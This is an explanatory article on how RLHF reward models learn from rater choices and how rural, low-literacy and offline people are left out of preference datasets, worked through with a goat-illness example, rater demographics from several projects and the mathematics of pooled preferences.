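# What reward models learn when rural and low-literacy users are missing from preference data

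## How do reward models learn from people's choices, and who are the missing people?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of their manner from people who compare answers. A company shows a person, called a rater, two or more answers to the same question, and the rater picks the best one. The collected picks are called preference data. The company uses this data to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. The company then adjusts the chat model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

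Most raters are online, have had many years of schooling and read long text easily. Rural people and people who read with difficulty are seldom among them, or are included without anyone recording it. How much this matters depends on what a reward model learns from people's choices and on which missing people we mean. Living in a village, leaving school at twelve and being unable to read English are separate traits, though one person may have all three.

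### From a choice to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model further to get higher scores from the reward model.

For example, a user might type the prompt "My goat has stopped eating. What should I do?" The language model then produces two answers. Answer A has 350 words, with headings and eight possible causes. Answer B has three sentences and tells the owner to feel the goat's left flank and fetch a vet at once if it is swollen and tight. A rater reads both and picks A.

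Many rating screens let raters show how strongly they prefer one answer. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others use an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Lambert explains in the book's chapter on preference data that developers still reduce these ratings to a binary signal before they train the reward model. That signal records that the rater preferred A to B, but not whether they liked the eight causes, the headings or just the look of thoroughness.

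The standard way to get from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, and a high score alone is not evidence that an answer is good.

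Training infers the scores from the recorded choices. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the training program adjusts the reward model to minimize the total. With the scores above, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and a rater who picks B adds 1.31, so choices the model rated as less likely have a larger effect on the scores. If 100 people judged this one pair and 73 of them picked A, the total would be lowest at a score difference of almost exactly 1. The scores amount to a vote count among the people who did the choosing, which merges any disagreements between them. Real datasets rarely hold 100 judgments of one pair, but the reward model applies what it learns from one pair to similar pairs, so it can score an answer that nobody has rated.

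A standard reward model receives the prompt and an answer, but no description of the user. If a veterinary student and a herder who reads slowly both type the goat question in the same words, the model gives any answer the same score for both of them. Spelling, dialect or the name of a village in a prompt can hint at who wrote it, and a reward model can respond to those clues. But it can learn to respond usefully only if similar clues appeared in the training data alongside somebody's choices.

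Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but no separate reward model. It trains the language model itself to make chosen answers more probable and rejected answers less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scaled change in an answer's log-probability as that answer's score, so it depends on the same people's choices as RLHF does.

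Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify, and separates it from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. So if a model serves people worse because they are missing from the data, the problems are more likely to be in an answer's length, tone, layout and choice of what to mention than in its arithmetic. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models' preference data is unknown. As of 2026, he finds no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

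### Who the missing people are

Five descriptions of the missing people are in use, and writers often slide from one to another.

| Description | Meaning | Someone who fits this description only |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | Lives outside towns and cities, wherever the national statistics office draws that line | A doctor in a Danish village |
| Low-literacy | Cannot comfortably read or write the text a task requires, whatever their schooling | A London shop manager with a diploma and severe dyslexia |
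| Little schooling | Left before finishing upper-secondary school | A Dublin electrician who left at fifteen and reads two newspapers a day |
| Low English proficiency | Cannot comfortably read or write English, whatever their command of other languages | A chemist in Budapest who works in Hungarian |
| Offline | Does not use the internet | A retired judge in Chicago who never took it up |

The number of people counted as illiterate depends heavily on how literacy is defined, and UNESCO, the UN's education agency, uses a low threshold. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2025) defines people aged 15 or over as literate if they can read, write and understand a short, simple statement about their daily life. In 2024, 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy, two-thirds of them women, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, which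 relays the UNESCO figures. Six in ten illiterate adults live in sub-Saharan Africa or Central and Southern Asia. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used the 739 million figure for International Literacy Day in September 2026.

Someone can meet that standard and still be far from able to compare the two goat answers. The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is a more demanding test that grades people aged 16 to 65 by what they can do with written texts. The OECD's *Adult literacy skills* reports that, on average across participating member countries, 26% of adults score at Level 1 or below in literacy, from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. Readers at Level 1 can manage short texts and organised lists where the information is clearly marked. Those below it can at best follow short, simple sentences. Only 12% reach the top two levels,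 where people can handle long, dense texts over several pages. The survey doesn't test exactly what a rater does, but comparing two 350-word answers probably takes more than Level 1 skills.

The OECD's larger figure, "one in three", covers low skills in literacy or numeracy, though it is often cited as a literacy rate. The 31% in the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* counts everyone at or below Level 1 in either skill, so it includes people who read well but struggle with numbers. Most of these adults can understand basic sentences, but reading takes them effort, according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy*. Many low-literacy users could therefore get through answer A, but slowly, and some would stop halfway.

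Datasets almost never include a reading test, so researchers usually use years of schooling as a proxy for literacy. The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* shows that this proxy is rough. Of adults who did not complete upper-secondary school, 54% have low literacy or numeracy, but so do 16% of people with a university-level qualification. The OECD's analysts also tried to predict who has low skills from easily observed traits. Education was the best single predictor in most of the countries. Given one adult with low skills and one without, a model using only education picked out the one with low skills about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding occupation, parents' education and the other traits raised the accuracy to 78%. The OECD does not list rural residence among the traits, so we can't tell from these results how well it would predict low skills.

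Low literacy scores can also reflect the language of the test. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the best predictor of low skills was whether a person's native language differed from the test language. For people who could not take the full assessment because of a language barrier, the survey had a short doorstep questionnaire in 43 languages. OECD analysts found that 31% of those who answered it had a post-secondary qualification or higher, and in Finland, Hungary and the Netherlands more than half did. The language barrier was with the host country's language, which is usually not English, but the same should apply to English, so a person who reads an English answer badly may be an excellent reader in another language. Poor reading also does not imply poor reasoning in general, since the OECD reports that a fifth of adults with low literacy reach Level 2 in numeracy.

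ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 82% of urban residents and 63% of rural residents use the internet. About 2 billion people are offline. Most rural people are therefore online, but the link between living in a rural area and being offline varies widely from place to place. In ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025), urban residents of high-income countries were only 1.1 times as likely to be online as rural ones. The ratio was 2.6 in Africa, and just 14% of rural people in low-income countries used the internet. (The 2025 edition gave world figures of 85% and 58%, but ITU revises its past estimates every year, so the two editions do not show a trend.) A rural sample in a rich country may consist almost entirely of people who are online and went to school, while an online survey in a poor country would miss most rural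 people.

### Four ways to be absent

The goat's owner could be missing from the raters, the prompt writers, the range of candidate answers, or the tests that developers run on the finished model. Fixing one of these gaps does not fix the others.

When people say she is missing from preference data, they usually mean that she is not a rater. Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the preference datasets for the most popular models. Some applications also ask their own users to choose between two answers. Both methods require reading, and neither is likely to reach someone who is offline. Hiring her would not fully solve the problem, because companies that buy preference data agree detailed instructions with the firms that supply it, so a rater's choices reflect both her own taste and the buyer's rules. If those rules favour thoroughness, she may pick a long answer that she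 would never have finished reading at home.

In Lambert's account, prompts set the distribution of topics on which a model trains. Developers sometimes treat writing prompts and judging answers as separate jobs, so rural raters could judge thousands of answers about Python code and city breaks without contributing a single question of their own. They would still be listed as present in the dataset. But a reward model trained on it would have to extrapolate from other material to score advice on a sick goat, or answers to questions that were written in dialect or began as voice messages.

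Gaps in the candidate answers are harder to notice. Developers prefer to collect choices between answers from the model they are training, or from a close relative, because models answer differently and the scores need to be accurate for the answers this model gives. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen. Suppose that the owner would score the short answer B at 3, the long answer A at 1 and another long answer, C, at 0, but sees only A and C. By the Bradley–Terry formula she would take B over A 88% of the time. She picks A over C, and the data now contain one more vote for a long answer. Neither the five-point nor the eight-point scale lets her say that she wants something shorter than both. A conversation with several turns traditionally continues from the chosen answer, so her next question follows a text she did not much want.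 Adding a thousand more raters like her would not fix the gap, because they would not see B either.

A common check on a reward model is its agreement rate, the share of a group's pairwise choices that it predicts correctly. The easiest choices to test it on are ones held back from the same raters who supplied the training data. Developers also compare finished chat models by popular vote on sites such as Arena, where visitors see two answers and pick one. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 50% of low-literacy users' choices, which is no better than chance, and 75% of other users' choices. If low-literacy users supply 2% of the test choices, the overall agreement rate is 74.5%. If they supply none, the rate is 75%, so leaving them out makes the model look slightly better. Only a separate rate for low-literacy users would show the failure, and computing it requires a record of which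 raters belong to that group.

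## Who has rated AI answers, and who was screened out?

Developers who published demographic data on their raters usually asked them about schooling and sometimes about English. None of the rating projects below published a count of rural raters. Several published their hiring rules, which matter as much as the head counts because a rule about writing skill or laptops can unintentionally exclude people.

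### The first raters, 2020 to 2022

Five early projects surveyed the people who judged or tested their models' outputs. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model on people's choices between summaries. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to many kinds of requests and produced InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected people's choices between answers to train a general assistant, and Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid people to provoke harmful answers. At DeepMind, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue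 agents via targeted human judgements*, described Sparrow, a chat model that shows web excerpts as evidence.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) later compared the five surveys. The head counts in the fourth column are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Project | Survey respondents | Without a university degree | Number of people | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
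| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 21 | 14.3% | 3 | 60% US, 7% UK, 7% Philippines |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 of 40 | 10.5% | 2 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US (by nationality) |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | 28 | 17.9% | 5 | All US |
| Anthropic red team, 2022 | 115 of 324 | 34.8% | 40 | All US |
| Sparrow, 2022 | 533 | 0% | 0 | All UK |

These figures are old, and most of the groups were small. Across the five surveys, 50 of 716 respondents had no degree, and 40 of those 50 were Anthropic's red-teamers, whose job was to attack the model. Ganguli and colleagues report that even among the red-teamers, 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the US census.

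Lacking a degree is a poor proxy for having little schooling, and a worse one for low literacy. Both of the InstructGPT survey respondents without a degree had finished high school. Country is no better as a proxy. Nine in ten respondents had a degree, even though some 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi and so came from poorer parts of the world. The published survey does not report whether any respondents lived in a village.

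A group's share of the raters can also differ a great deal from its share of the judgments. About 50 of the roughly 300 red-teamers wrote some 80% of the attacks. For the Anthropic assistant, Bai and colleagues sent high-priority work to about 30 "select" workers. Roughly half of them came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and this half usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. (They held the platform's "Masters" qualification, which is a badge for workers and not a university degree.)

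Sparrow's zero among 533 respondents cannot be luck. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says labelers are generally expected to have a suitable education and excellent English, and cites Sparrow as the example. Sparrow's raters also had to click through a tutorial, pass comprehension checks and, for many answers, read web excerpts. Anthropic's researchers instead picked people who wrote well, on the hypothesis that good writers would be better judges of what is helpful and harmless, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This was in effect a literacy test, and it would have excluded a low-literacy user with excellent judgment about sick goats.

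### PRISM's wider net

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM because datasets like these included so little information about the people whose preferences they recorded. In November and December 2023, they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then wrote their own prompts and scored answers from 21 language models in a total of 8,011 conversations. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can test how results change depending on whose scores they include.

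PRISM is a clear improvement by the measure in the table above, since 40.8% of its participants had no university degree. But only 43 participants, or 2.9%, had not completed secondary school. Of these, 24 had some secondary schooling, 16 had finished only primary school and 3 had not finished primary school. If these 43 took part as much as everyone else did, they supplied about 230 of the conversations. Seven participants described their English as basic and another 42 as intermediate.

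Those 43 people are probably unusual among people with little schooling, because of what they had to get through to take part:

- Prolific had to list them as fluent in English. (The seven who told the researchers that their English was basic show that this filter leaked.)
- They needed a laptop or desktop computer. The consent form told people on mobile devices that the task would not work for them, which ruled out anyone whose only connection is a phone.
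- They had to write. The survey asked for a description of their values and a set of instructions for an ideal AI, and participants wrote about 45 words for each on average. After every conversation they wrote feedback too.

If the OECD's rate of 54% for adults with this little schooling applied here, about 23 of the 43 would have low literacy or numeracy, but the true number is surely smaller. A researcher who uses schooling as a proxy for literacy in PRISM is therefore mostly studying people who left school early but read and write English on a computer for pay. Their views are useful, but they can't show what someone who struggles with text would have chosen.

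PRISM's demographic questions cover age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. None covers urban or rural residence, so the number of rural participants is unknown.

The recruitment rules also limited which countries were represented. Kirk and colleagues wanted people who were born in the country they lived in, so that expatriates would not speak for their countries of birth. Under that rule and the English one, all 6,584 of Prolific's eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. Nineteen were born in Nigeria, nine in India and four in Bangladesh, but the residence table shows nobody living in any of those countries. Apart from Israel, the only Asian countries in the table are Japan, with 11 residents, and South Korea, with 7.

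PRISM includes "census-representative" samples for the US and the UK. Prolific matched these samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but not on schooling or where in the country people live, so even a perfectly matched sample could consist entirely of graduates in large cities. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM still skews White, educated and Western, and that its participants must be "digital natives". They include education among the things future samples should control for.

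PRISM's limit on answer length also restricts what it can show about people who find reading hard. The researchers instructed the models to keep answers within 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the scores and partly to spare participants fatigue. The models often exceeded the limit, but answers still averaged only 89 words, so hardly anyone in PRISM would have faced a choice like the goat owner's, between 350 words and three sentences.

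### Community Alignment's attempt to balance on education

The most direct attempt to recruit less-schooled raters came from Meta. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They collected it in two waves in 2025, using candidate answers designed to differ in the values they express. A typical rater made 67 comparisons. Raters worked in their country's main language, except in India, where they worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better.

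Meta wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, rather than its whole population, in age, gender, education and ethnicity, and gave its vendor target figures. (For ethnicity it had no figures on AI users and used the census or something similar.) This choice of target matters more than any shortfall in meeting it. Even perfect recruitment would have left out villagers who are offline, because the targets gave no weight to people who don't use AI. If AI users tend to have more schooling than their neighbours, the raters would have too. A sample of current users also can't show whether other people stay away because the answers are hard to read, although a company might reasonably say that it serves the users it has.

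The vendor missed the education targets. Zhang and colleagues call education the most challenging trait to balance, and they stopped trying to balance it. They ran the second wave to reach groups the first had missed, then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people, which matches its targets, within a margin, only on age, gender and ethnicity.

| Country | Raters | Completed post-secondary education | At most secondary school | At most secondary school, balanced subset |
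|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 74.1% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
| France | 505 | 77.4% | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| India | 1,192 | 81.7% | 14.9% | 22.5% |
| Italy | 531 | 74.5% | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| United States | 672 | 77.1% | 8.2% | 9.4% |

About 470 of the 3,603 raters, or 13%, had at most completed secondary school. This category combines people who finished secondary school with people who left school at age ten, which makes it impossible to count the raters comparable to PRISM's 43. India, the poorest of the five countries, supplied the most highly schooled raters. Its balanced subset looks better on education than its full sample, although the researchers did not select for education. The people they dropped to correct other imbalances, such as a 69% share of men, must have been mostly graduates.

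Zhang and colleagues offer several reasons. Crowdworkers tend to be well educated everywhere, and some of the countries have wide gaps in schooling. The researchers also narrowed the pool themselves by writing all the instructions in English and requiring some proficiency in it, even from people who would rate answers in Hindi or Portuguese. They required English because the vendor's managers checked quality by reading raters' explanations, which also had to be in English. A Brazilian farmer who read Portuguese well but knew no English could not have taken part.

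Those quality checks continued to filter people after they were hired. Every rater completed ten training tasks, some of which contained a hidden attention test where only one answer related to the prompt. Auditors graded samples of the written explanations as high, medium or low quality, and Meta removed raters who kept producing low-quality ones. More than 350 people were removed for failing several checks. Some were no doubt careless or pasting in AI text, but a rater with weak written English can also make a sincere choice and explain it badly. The paper does not break down the removed raters by education. Age was a similar barrier, since raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them over live video calls.

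Low pay does not seem to have been the obstacle. The vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the rater's education and country, compared with £9 for PRISM. Vendors evidently already know their raters' schooling and set pay partly by it. A buyer can therefore ask for people who left school early, as Meta did, and still not get enough of them.

For the same project, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the five countries for a separate study of how much preferences vary. YouGov did match them on education and region, though a region is something like a US state, which contains both cities and farms. Polling firms can evidently reach a broader public than labeling platforms do, at least for a survey of 20 prompts. These participants did not make the choices in Community Alignment.

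### Expert raters and user clicks

The raters behind the main commercial datasets have become less representative of the general public. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) asked who these professional raters were and how a lack of diversity among them would affect a model. Companies have published little that answers either question, so most recent evidence on hiring comes from related kinds of work.

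Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *OSWorld-Pro*, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, at the chip company NVIDIA. Their vendor recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience of similar work, who then had to pass tests of English and of the Linux operating system. The 25 annotators and reviewers produced more than 67,000 labels, which the researchers also used to check AI judges. For the Hindi tests in *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs*, Kamath, Singla and colleagues (2025) used five NVIDIA employees from various parts of India, chosen for their Hindi and with strong reading and writing skills. Neither project collected preference data, and marking Linux tasks requires knowing Linux, but the projects show whom a large AI company considered qualified to annotate in 2025 and 2026. If companies use similar people to choose between two answers about a goat,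 the degree requirement has no obvious purpose but still affects which kinds of answers are preferred.

Feedback from users could broaden the pool of raters, since anyone with an account can give it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) considers this a significant gain in diversity for ChatGPT, because users in 193 countries could give feedback as of January 2024. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that such feedback informs the reward model in a later round of training. Companies have not made public how heavily they weigh a user's click against a paid expert's judgment.

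A count of countries doesn't show who within them is clicking, but ITU's figures on internet access put an upper limit on the rural share. Even if everyone online used a chatbot and clicked equally often, a rural person would be only about three-quarters as likely as an urban one to click, and in low-income countries six in seven rural people couldn't click at all because they are offline. These figures measure internet access, not chatbot use, and the real gap is probably wider because people with little schooling or no English have less reason to use a product that works mainly through text.

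Besides direct choices between two answers, companies can use implicit signals. Lambert and colleagues list page-viewing time, closing a tab and repeating a question among them, and all three are ambiguous when the user reads with difficulty. She may spend four minutes on an answer because it interests her or because she is stuck in the second paragraph, and she may close the tab because she has what she needs or because she has given up. A system that treats long viewing times as approval would learn from her to write more of what she can't read. Clicks also come without survey data about the user, so developers who rely on them have even less chance of computing an agreement rate for low-literacy users than they had with 19 contractors.

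### Were raters ever meant to represent the public?

Developers have a reasonable reply to much of this, which is that they hired raters to do a job and not to sit as a sample of humanity. The philosopher Steve Coyne sets out when that reply works. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment can play:

- **Extension:** Raters apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If a rater and a designer disagree, the designer can simply overrule the rater.
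- **Evidence:** Raters supply independent evidence about something, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore it.
- **Authority:** Raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they stand for the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

Extension, evidence and authority call for different raters. For extension, a developer should hire whoever best reproduces the designers' judgments. For evidence about facts, it should hire experts, such as a vet who can say whether a goat's swollen left flank is an emergency. For evidence about what a community wants, Coyne allows either a representative pool or people who are good at detecting the community's views. In the goat's case, these might include a district vet who talks to herders every day. For authority, developers must select raters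 randomly or representatively and agree to be bound by the result. A skewed rater pool is a fault in itself only when the raters have authority or are polled as evidence of what their community wants.

To hire raters, Ouyang and colleagues ranked a set of answers themselves, had candidates rank the same answers, and measured how often the rankings agreed. Candidates also flagged sensitive text, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers used these results to choose candidates subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

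A screen like this can remove most of a group without anyone asking about schooling. Suppose the researchers like thorough answers, and candidates with degrees agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while candidates who read slowly and want short answers agree on 65%. If the test has 40 comparisons, OpenAI's 75% cutoff requires 30 matches. About 84% of the graduates and 12% of the slow readers would pass, so equal numbers of applicants from each group would produce a team with about seven graduates for every slow reader. (The agreement rates and test length are invented.) Under the extension model, this result is not a problem, because the test removed the people who would have copied the researchers least faithfully.

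The reply holds when the designers either get to decide the right answer or know it. Whether a chat model should name a drug dose or refuse is company policy, so a rater's village or schooling has no bearing on it. Extension can also protect people who are missing from the pool. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to favour clear language and to mark down overly long or rambling answers. A developer could also require short sentences whenever a prompt suggests that the user reads with difficulty, and train graduates to enforce the rule. That would probably be cheaper than finding and hiring low-literacy raters.

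Selecting raters for their agreement with researchers fails when the designers don't know the tastes of the users they want to please. If the researchers are wrong about which answers rural or low-literacy users can use, raters who agree with them will repeat the mistake thousands of times. Graduates who enforce a rule about clear language will judge clarity by what is clear to them. Preference tuning is largely a matter of style and taste, so this problem affects a large part of what the data are for.

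OpenAI's own instructions did not rely purely on extension either. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This uses the rater's taste as a guide to the user's, which works only if the two are alike. OpenAI had selected its labelers for resembling its researchers, so there was little reason to expect them to resemble low-literacy users as well.

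Some developers did acknowledge that representation matters. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the labelers should include members of the groups it affects. Google's paper on its chat model, *LaMDA* (2022), lists as a limitation that the crowdworkers may not fully reflect the user base. The extension defence doesn't apply to the two newest datasets, where it matters who the raters are because they were choosing on their own behalf. PRISM gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and Meta told its raters to rely solely on their own opinion and disregard what the company might value.

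Coyne advises against asking one pool of raters to do everything. For the goat question, a developer could have a vet check the facts, trained raters apply company policy, and people like the owner say which answer they could act on. The last group would be the hardest to hire. OpenAI's researchers wrote that for legal reasons they could not select contractors by demographic criteria. Meta's vendor did recruit to demographic targets, but it could not fill the places for people with less schooling.

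## What does a reward model learn about people who never rated anything?

A reward model will score an answer to anyone's question, even if nobody recorded that person's preferences. The score is then a guess based on what the raters chose, and its accuracy depends on how the person differs from them.

Suppose the goat's owner also grows maize and asks how much fertiliser to use. Answer A is 300 words long, covers soil tests and split applications, and gives the dose in kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Answer B gives the dose as one level bottle cap of fertiliser in each planting hole.

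A user who never rated anything will still agree with the raters on some points, and there her absence from the data does little harm. For example, both would reject an off-topic answer about lawns, so a reward model trained on the raters' choices scores that answer low and serves her as well as anyone.

On other points she will differ, and a very simple reward model shows that she can differ in two ways. Let the score be a weighted sum of two features:

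r = w₁ × length + w₂ × local units

Here "local units" is 1 if the answer measures in bottle caps and 0 if it uses kilograms per hectare. Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, and it equals w₁ times the difference in length plus w₂ times the difference in local units.

A user who never rated anything may weigh length differently from the raters. If raters like long answers, training makes w₁, the weight on length, positive, while her own choices would make it negative. The score is then wrong for her, but easy to correct. The data already contain long and short answers, so enough choices from people like her would pull w₁ down.

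She may also care about something that never varies in the data. If every candidate answer uses kilograms per hectare, the difference in local units is zero in every pair, and any value of w₂ fits the choices equally well. Hiring her to rate these pairs would not help, because her choices could not reveal what she thinks of bottle caps. A real reward model is a neural network trained on other text that mentions bottle caps, so it will still give answer B a score, but no rater's choice has tested how bottle caps affect that score.

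Real data can also fall between these two situations. If short answers always use bottle caps and long ones always use kilograms, the raters' choices show only the combined effect of length and unit, so nobody can tell which of the two the raters disliked in the short answers.

### The fertiliser question in numbers

Suppose, using made-up percentages, that raters prefer A 70% of the time and people like the owner prefer it 20% of the time. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts a percentage p into a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If people like the owner supply 5% of the choices, A wins 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 20% = 67.5% of them, and the gap is 0.73.

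The last column of the table below shows what happens when a developer tunes a chat model on these scores. Tuning normally includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the standard formula for the model that best balances score against penalty. For two answers it comes to:

odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

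The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The table uses β = 0.1 and assumes the model was equally likely to write A or B before tuning.

| Group's share of the choices | Choices for A | Score gap | Odds of A over B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 5% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 1,500 to 1 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

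Raters preferred A to B by 7 to 3, but the resulting model almost never writes B. Dividing by β multiplies the score gap by ten before the exponential, which turns a moderate preference into near-certainty. Adding 5% from the missing group cuts the odds in favor of A by a factor of three, but B's share of the answers only rises from about 2 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000, which the owner would never notice. Most of the visible change comes when the group nearly has enough votes to overturn the result. At a 30% share, the odds still favor A by 7 to 1.

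The exact odds depend heavily on β. With β = 1, they would be 2.3 to 1 with none of the group in the data and 2.1 to 1 with 5%. Real training also stops short of the ideal model the formula describes. The starting odds matter as much as the scores. If the untuned model wrote A a hundred times as often as B, it would still do so after tuning on perfectly balanced data, because a score gap of zero doesn't change the starting odds.

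Suppose the group makes up 40% of the population, so the 40% row has the correct shares. Counting everyone in proportion then gives a coin flip between A and B, which matches people's preferences only half the time. Always writing A would also match 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%). A model that could tell who was asking, and wrote A for people like the raters and B for people like the owner, would match 74%. Correct shares keep the group from being outvoted by accident, but a reward model that can't see who is asking can't gain the remaining 24 points.

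### What pooling does to hidden differences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. Examples include a rater's income, reading ability and mood, and the instructions the rater received.

The main example is an imaginary company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

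The data includes the poorer students in this story, but they were outnumbered, and their choices could not show how much was at stake. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but 80% of the choices go against mentioning it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their model, each person picks the answer they like better, so mild and strong preferences are recorded the same way. A long answer may be useless to the owner, while a graduate who prefers it might have managed well with the short one, but the data would show one vote each. They acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it could mean catering to whoever has the most extreme ones.

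A pooled reward model computes something close to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often. Under this rule, an answer's rank depends on which other answers were available. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the other 40% prefer B to A. Now add answer C, a clumsier version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, but the 40% still prefer C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the higher score although most people prefer A.

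If the extra answer is instead a clumsier version of A, A's average rises to 80% and B's stays at 40%. This case is probably more realistic, since a model that tends to write long answers will supply mostly long candidates. So the mix of candidate answers can skew the scores even if the raters are a perfect sample of the population.

Pooling is harmless in some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit if the hidden differences act like random noise, affecting every answer independently and in the same way. Raters' moods might meet this condition, but difficulty with reading does not, because it lowers the value of every long answer for the same people.

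The same paper proposes detecting hidden context by training the reward model to output a range of scores instead of a single number. The researchers tried this on Anthropic's assistant data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text of the answers could explain, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the method gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two mixed together, so the disagreement showed up without anyone labelling it. The method can warn a developer about disagreement among people in the data, but not about a group whose choices are missing from it, because that group adds no disagreement.

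### How far off must a single reward be?

Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower limit on the harm that pooling does to a distinctive group, and call it an impossibility result. Their reward model is a weighted sum of features, like the one above but with more features. If φ is the list of weights learned from everyone's choices, and φ_u is the list that would suit group u, then the distance between them satisfies

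‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the data, D is a cap on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for the fertiliser question.

That example shows the main idea of the proof. The pooled model predicts a mixture of the two groups' choices, so its prediction for group u is off by exactly ε(1 − η). With no data from the group, it predicts that they choose A 70% of the time when they actually choose it 20% of the time, an error of 50 points. The error is 47.5 points if they make up 5% of the data, and still 30 points if they make up 40%, their true share. The rest of the proof converts this error in probabilities into a distance between weights, and then into a loss for the group after tuning. That loss is at least a constant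 times ‖φ − φ_u‖²/β², so a weaker KL penalty raises the minimum loss.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The score is a weighted sum of features of limited size.
- The amount of data is unlimited, so that all of the error comes from disagreement and none from small samples.
- The chat model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.
- One group is further from the others than any other group is.

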